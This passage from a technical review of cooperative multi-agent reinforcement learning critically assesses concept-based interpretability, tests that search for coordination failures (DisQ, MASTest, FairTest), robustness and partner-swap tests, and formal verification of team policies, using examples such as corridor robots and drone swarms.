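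This also affects the comparisons, because VDN and QMIX agents act on local histories alone. The difference could matter, as shown by a foraging test in which six agents searched a 10 × 10 grid and the researchers varied how far each could see. Their method did equally well at every range, while MA²E did much worse at short ranges and caught up when agents could see eight squares in each direction. The paper attributes this to its concept-based representation. Sharing information would have the same effect, since each agent sees a 5 × 5 area at the shortest range, and four well-placed agents can cover the whole grid. Testing a version in which each agent infers the context from its own concepts would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

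### Do the concepts mean what their labels say?

The researchers labelled the slots after training. For a team of 3 Stalkers fighting 5 Zealots, they measured how strongly each slot affected the reconstruction of each part of the observation, then matched 11 parts to 11 different slots. Slot 2 became "enemy unit 1 tracking", for example, and slot 11 became "self-state". This procedure assigns every part a slot, even if no slot specialises in that part. It also measures what a slot contributes to reconstructing the observation, which may differ from how the agent uses the slot to choose actions.

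The researchers switched individual slots off (p = 0) and also fixed them on (p = 1). The unmodified team won every battle.

| Slot's label | Win rate when off | Win rate when on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enemy 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Enemy 2 | 60% | 60% |
| Enemy 3 | 0% | 30% |
| Enemy 4 | 60% | 70% |
| Enemy 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Self-state | 0% | 60% |
| Movement direction | 10% | 70% |
| Teammate 1 | 90% | 80% |
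| Teammate 2 | 90% | 90% |

With ten battles per setting, the difference between 0% and 70% is convincing, but the one between 60% and 90% could be chance. Even the large drops don't prove that the policy uses the slots as labelled. The five enemies are all Zealots, so it is odd that losing track of the third is fatal when losing track of the fifth makes the team lose only three more battles in ten. The team may have memorised an order of attack, or the slots may carry information beyond what their labels describe. The experiment recorded only win rates. A better test would switch off the slot for enemy 3 and check whether the agents stop reacting to that enemy in particular.

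The best evidence for a label comes from tracking slot 2 through one battle. The slot's activation fell when enemy 1 moved away, rose when it came close again, and dropped sharply when it died. This fits the label well, but it covers one slot of one agent in one episode, and the paper doesn't show how the slot responded to the other four enemies.

The remaining evidence is weaker. The slots' contents form well-separated clusters when plotted, but we would expect some separation whatever the slots mean, because each has its own output layer. In an example battle, one agent's share of attention on a particular teammate rose from a nearly even split at the start to 0.541. Although this shift is tiny, the paper presents it as a sign of who depends on whom.

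The slots also don't force the network to leave anything out, because together they hold 256 numbers, four times as many as the history summary that feeds them. The narrowest point is the weighted sum just before the utilities, which has only 16 numbers, all unlabelled.

### What readability costs

Poupart and colleagues argue that readable designs scale poorly and are too inflexible for complex tasks and multi-agent dynamics. Most of the results seem to contradict them:

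| Design | Compared with | Performance | Evidence for readability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAVIPER | MADDPG networks | More than 75% of the original score when one agent switches to a tree of depth 6 | Small trees, and a chart of what they ask about |
| NA²Q | VDN and QMIX | Best or close to it in nearly all of 12 SMAC battles | Example pictures, and similar curves over ten runs |
| CMQ | VDN and QMIX | Slightly ahead of VDN and well ahead of QMIX in hard battles | Example pictures |
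| Concept bottleneck policies | Ordinary policies | About the same | Interventions |
| Escaping Local Views | VDN and QMIX | Equal in easy battles, ahead in hard ones | Interventions and example pictures |

None of these papers reports a comparison with MAPPO on the same tasks, and none tested whether people could use the readable parts to predict what a team would do.

Most of these designs barely restrict the deployed agents, so the fact that they perform no worse is less impressive than it looks. NA²Q and CMQ agents are ordinary recurrent networks once training ends. The agents in *Escaping Local Views* have more information than their competitors. Grupen and colleagues' bottleneck does restrict the policy, but the simulator's concept labels also give the network extra guidance during training.

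Trees restrict the agents most, and the loss is easiest to see with them. Milani and colleagues tested them on cooperating teams of only two or three agents. In the predator-prey chase, each agent's observation had at most 24 numbers, most of them simplified to little more than a direction. Their trees also have no memory, so the east corridor robot could use one only if its observation included a clock.

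## Testing teams for coordination failures

Most trained teams have no readable parts, so an auditor has to judge them by what they do. Suppose both corridor robots enter at once and collide. Each learned to enter because its training partner always waited. Gross and colleagues call this a coordination failure, meaning that the agents' choices are incompatible even though each agent takes the action it estimates to be best and could do its own job well enough.

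An auditor can't identify a coordination failure from a low team reward alone. The corridor team also scores 0 if the east robot breaks down in the entrance, which is that robot's fault alone, or if rubble fills the corridor, which isn't any robot's fault. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to examine the episode, or change something and run it again.

### DisQ: comparing what the agents expect

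DisQ, short for "disagreeing Q-values", is a filter that picks out promising test cases before anyone runs them. A test case is a starting position. The idea is that agents trained on a shared reward should expect about the same return from the same situation, so a large disagreement may be a sign of trouble. For a start s, the method takes each agent's highest action-value and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

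D(s) = Σ | max Q_i(o_i, ·) − max Q_j(o_j, ·) |

D(s) is the sum of the absolute differences between each pair of agents' Q-values at a starting state s. If three agents have Q-values of −40, −42 and −47, then D(s) = 2 + 7 + 5 = 14. A starting state has a Q-value gap if D(s) exceeds a threshold λ.

Gross and colleagues set λ by measuring D at 25 random starts and taking the value that 90% of the measurements fall below, so about one start in ten should pass the filter. With so few measurements, the share that passed averaged 12.8% and usually fell between 4% and 25%. Rejecting a start takes one calculation per agent and no simulation.

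The researchers used four environments:

- In Simple Spread, two to six agents cover landmarks without colliding.
- In Speaker Listener, one agent knows which landmark is the target and has to direct the other to it.
- In Coin Collector, agents gather coins on a grid before time runs out.
- In Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals the knight.

The study trained every team in two ways, called "centralised" and "decentralised". "Centralised" here means parameter sharing, with all the agents using one Q-network. It doesn't refer to VDN or QMIX, neither of which the study tested. "Decentralised" means independent Q-learning, with a separate network for each agent.

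The researchers generated candidate starts either at random or by genetic search, which breeds new starts from the two that gave the lowest rewards. They tested 1,000 candidate starts with each method and repeated this 25 times. An episode counts as a failure if its reward is among the lowest 5% that random testing produced for the same team. Random testing therefore has a failure rate of about 5% by construction, or slightly more where many episodes tie.

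| Team | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker Listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread with 2 agents, separate networks | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Coin Collector, separate networks | 5.6% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, separate networks | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| Speaker Listener, shared network | 5.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 18.2% |
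| Coin Collector, shared network | 8.6% | 13.2% | 15.3% | 25.0% |
| Simple Spread with 3 agents, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |

Genetic search with DisQ had the highest failure rate, with 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes (23%), compared with 1,250 in 25,000 (5%) for random testing. Some of this gain comes from the genetic search, which found 2,691 failures in 25,000 episodes (11%) without the DisQ filter. The filter roughly doubled the failure rate whether the starts came from genetic search or random testing.

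Adding DisQ to random testing raised the failure rate in 12 of the 16 combinations of environment, team size and training, and the increase was significant in ten. Adding it to genetic search raised the rate in eight combinations and lowered it in eight. DisQ therefore improves random testing fairly reliably, but it does not reliably improve genetic search, which already looks for low rewards.

### Where DisQ fails

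In Simple Spread with three agents and a shared network, DisQ selected starts that were safer than random ones, and a genetic search that worked well alone stopped working when DisQ was added. In Coin Collector, DisQ didn't help with separate networks. With a shared network, the failure rate rose, but the average reward also rose by 10% to 29%, because the selected episodes were more extreme in both directions. Genetic search alone had the same effect, so DisQ may not be the cause.

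DisQ made no real difference in Knight Wizard Zombies, where the agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in reward. Most failures there never showed a gap (85% with a shared network and 63% with separate ones). In Simple Spread with two agents and separate networks, 22% of failures had a gap at the start, 60% developed one later and 18% never did. Checking for a gap throughout the episode could catch more of these failures, but it would raise many false alarms, since 38% of the episodes that didn't fail also showed a gap at some point.

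The filter also depends on well-trained values. In some cases, shared-network teams at intermediate stages of training had fewer failures at the starts DisQ chose than at random ones.

### What a gap means

Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their reward threshold can't distinguish coordination failures from one agent's mistakes. As a check, they counted collisions in Simple Spread with two agents. With separate networks, collisions were more common when reward was low, occurring in 47.6% of failing episodes and 21.7% of the others. However, more than half of the failures involved no collision.

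A bigger problem is that DisQ's best results seem to come from teams that had not learned to communicate. In their check on Speaker Listener with separate networks, the listener ended up nearest the wrong landmark in 99.2% of failing episodes, but also in 64.4% of the other episodes. Over all episodes, it was nearest the right landmark about 34% of the time, which is about what chance would give with the three landmarks in the standard version of the game. The figures for the shared network are almost the same. These results are therefore weak evidence that DisQ can find rare lapses in a team that coordinates well.

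Agents can also disagree because they have different information. The speaker knows the target but not how far the listener has to travel, and the listener knows the distances but not the target. If the listener starts far from every landmark, it should expect a lower score than the speaker does. The gap then indicates a hard starting position, from which the team will tend to score badly even if both agents do everything right.

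The premise fails altogether for VDN and QMIX, whose utilities are not separate estimates of the same return. A VDN agent that is about to deliver an item should have a higher utility than its idle partner. VDN's arbitrary offsets cause a further problem that calibration doesn't remove. If the offsets put agent 1's utilities far above agent 2's, the filter will choose starts where agent 1's utility is unusually high and miss those where agent 2's is. DisQ doesn't work for MAPPO either, because the agents share a critic and there is no gap to measure.

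Coordination can also fail from a start without a gap. For example, two agents from XOR-game teams that settled on opposite conventions each expect a score of 1, so D = 0, but together they score 0. DisQ would skip this start, even though the failure is purely one of coordination.

### Searching for different kinds of failure

A search that only minimises reward may find the same failure repeatedly. *Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MASTest, which searches for a wider range of failures. MASTest keeps a collection of test episodes and creates new ones by changing an action at a critical moment. It favours episodes that differ from earlier ones in both individual and team behaviour. MASTest found 71% to 300% more failure patterns than other methods in a navigation task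 and 50% to 500% more in StarCraft II.

Because MASTest changes agents' actions, a failure may show only that the team couldn't recover from an action it would never have taken on its own. An auditor can check this by running the team from a similar position without changing its actions.

The results also depend on what counts as a failure. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, look for episodes in which the agents' individual rewards are very uneven, something a high team reward can hide. They measure evenness with Jain's index:

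J = (x_1 + … + x_N)² / ( N (x_1² + … + x_N²) )

Here x_i is agent i's total reward. If two foragers earn 5 each and a third earns nothing, J = 100/(3 × 50) = 0.67, which is the failure threshold in the foraging task. The table shows the average number of such failures found per run in teams trained with QMIX.

| Task | Random testing | MASTest | FairTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covering landmarks | 96 | 35 | 1,055 |
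| Foraging | 4,707 | 4,040 | 19,403 |
| Chasing prey | 433 | 47 | 1,931 |

MASTest did worse than random testing in all three tasks, and its foraging results varied enormously between runs. But it wasn't designed to look for uneven rewards, so these results are weak evidence of how well it finds other failures. FairTest's lead is also hard to interpret. Wang and Xie state a budget of 18,000 episodes for every method, yet they report more than 19,000 failures for FairTest in foraging. Each of FairTest's three rounds also begins with 7,500 random episodes, which alone add up to 22,500.

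An uneven result may point to a lazy agent, but it can also come from good teamwork. In the chase, each predator's reward falls as it gets farther from the prey, so a predator that hangs back to cut off an escape route would earn less and seem unfairly treated.

If a search like this finds nothing, the auditor knows that one kind of failure is hard to find with one method and budget. Other kinds of failure and positions the search never reached remain untested.

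### Disturbing the team

Disturbance tests check how well a team copes when something goes wrong. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on teams trained with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO. The 18 simulated tasks involved robot hands, quadrotors, traffic control and power grids. The researchers used 13 disturbances:

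| What they disturbed | How | Which agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observations | Random noise, the worst change at each step, or a learned attack | All agents (strength 0.1) or one agent (strength 0.2) |
| Actions | Mixing in a random, worst-case or learned harmful policy | All agents (strength 0.1) or one agent (strength 0.2) |
| Environment | Changing properties such as mass or speed, and taking the worst of 50 runs | The whole team |

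Each team received two scores. Robustness is the team's reward during the disturbance, and resilience is its reward after the disturbance stops, starting from whatever position the team has ended up in. If something briefly delays the robot in the west corridor, resilience depends on whether the two robots can coordinate again afterwards.

Teams that did well under normal conditions also tended to cope well with mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances got stronger. How well a team coped with one kind of disturbance was a poor predictor of how well it coped with another. MADDPG teams did better with noisy actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO teams did better with noisy observations.

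The paper overstates its result when it describes observation, action and environment disturbances as uncorrelated. Its statistical test shows only that correlations between these categories are lower than correlations within them. The paper also describes disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all agents as uncorrelated, but the single-agent disturbances were twice as strong, so the difference may not be due to the number of agents.

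In half of the tasks, training settings such as learning rates affected the scores more than the choice of algorithm did. Parameter sharing often made teams less robust. We therefore can't generalise a good result from one team to all MAPPO teams.

A team that passes a disturbance test can tolerate that kind of disturbance, at that strength, in the agents that received it. The test doesn't show whether the team would cope with a partner that behaves sensibly but follows a different convention. Mixing another policy into one agent's actions comes closest to testing this, but that agent still mostly follows its own policy.

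### Replacing a partner

Swapping in an agent from another training run tests conventions directly. Suppose the corridor team from run A sends the west robot first, and the team from run B sends the east robot first. In both teams, the second robot waits five steps.

| West robot | East robot | What happens | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run A | Run A | West goes first | 10 |
| Run B | Run B | East goes first | 10 |
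| Run A | Run B | Both enter at once and collide | 0 |
| Run B | Run A | Both wait five steps, then enter and collide | 0 |

The first two rows show that all four robots can do their jobs, so the failures in the last two rows must come from how the robots' choices combine. A low reward in a single team could not establish this. The test follows the same procedure as cross-play, which researchers used to find the clashing conventions in Hanabi.

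The auditor needs several replacements. If half of all training runs produce the opposite convention, a single replacement has a 50% chance of revealing the clash, and five have a 97% chance. But if only one run in ten produces it, an auditor who tries five replacements still has a 59% chance of missing the clash.

Failing this test is not always a defect. If the robots always work as a pair and developers always retrain them together, an arbitrary convention does no harm. The result matters if someone might replace or update one robot alone. An agent that passes can work with the partners in the test, but the original team could still have other faults.

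Changing the size of a trained team tests whether its coordination depends on having a fixed set of members. If three robots each cover the door that matches their number, removing robot 2 may leave door 2 uncovered even when robot 1 has nothing urgent to do. Adding a robot may be impossible if the networks expect a fixed number of teammates. Gross and colleagues' experiments with two to six agents don't test this, because they trained a separate team for each size. A team that still does its task after losing one member can reassign that member's work, but losing a different member, or two at once, needs a separate test.

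### Proving what a team will do

Tests cover only the episodes someone runs, while formal verification tries to prove a property for every case in a defined set. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verification. Step-wise verification takes a range of inputs, such as all sensor readings close to "obstacle ahead", and checks whether the network could choose a forbidden action for any of them. Its tools are the most mature, but they don't check what happens after that action. Multi-step verification covers whole sequences of actions and their effects, but takes much more computation.

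For teams, it also matters whether the property concerns each agent or the agents together. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) checks each agent separately. Its method, RNN-ProVe, estimates what share of an agent's possible memories would lead it to a wrong action in a given situation. It draws memory contents at random and uses a trained classifier to discard those that could not arise in practice. In a small navigation task with one agent, skipping this filtering raised the estimated share of violations from about 1.4% to 24%.

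The method was applied to CTDE agents that have to push a box together. Each agent should choose "push" when it stands in front of the box.

| Grid | Share of violations, worst agent | Margin of error at 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 × 10 | 1.18% | 1.76 points |
| 20 × 20 | 1.73% | 2.12 points |

The margins of error are larger than the estimates, so the true shares could be close to zero or above 2.9% and 3.8%. The team's figure is its worst agent's figure, which is lower than the chance that at least one agent fails to push. If two agents each fail independently 1.18% of the time, at least one fails 2.3% of the time. The method also counts possible memories without weighting them by how often they occur.

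Checking agents one at a time works for the box because the right action for each agent is known in advance. But either robot may enter the corridor as long as the other waits. Both could pass separate checks and still collide, so the property to check has to be about the pair, namely that they are never in the corridor together.

*An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (2021) already included joint requirements of this type, such as that the probability of all the agents getting caught must be below 0.15. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) combines the agents' networks into one joint policy and checks that policy directly. But its agents take turns acting and observe the full state, which removes most of what makes a Dec-POMDP difficult.

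Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, get closer to a realistic team. Their drones, trained with recurrent MAPPO, search a 20 × 20 grid for three targets and send each other one of 128 possible messages at each step. The method has four stages:

1. It describes each drone's situation with 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target.
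2. It trains a decision tree to imitate each drone's network. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time.
3. It translates the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events.
4. It checks 18 properties. For collisions, it examines each pair of drones and adds up the probabilities, which avoids building the full joint state space.

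The sum of the collision probabilities for each pair of drones is an upper limit on the chance of any collision, provided those probabilities are right. Five drones form 10 pairs and seven form 21. The whole check took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and almost four hours for seven.

The five-drone team met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five on safety. Its collision probability was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. It failed the other two requirements, which were capturing everything within 200 steps (43.8%, against a required 50%) and dividing up roles (68.8%, against a required 75%).

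These figures describe the trees, not the networks that the drones run on. Farooq and Iqbal prove a limit on how much the two can differ, but it is useless here. It adds the 2.1% disagreement once for each of the 200 steps, which gives 420% and so doesn't rule out any collision probability for the networks. They therefore simulated 10,000 episodes with the original networks and found collisions in 0.2% of them. This is reassuring, but it is a test result rather than a proof.

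The figures for the pairs are uncertain too, because they rely on estimates of how the other drones behave. With seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal put the largest possible error at 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 percentage points. This alone exceeds the 1% limit, which contradicts their claim that the total would still be well below it. The results also assume that the drones start at random positions on the grid, so a team that takes off in a tight cluster would need a new check.
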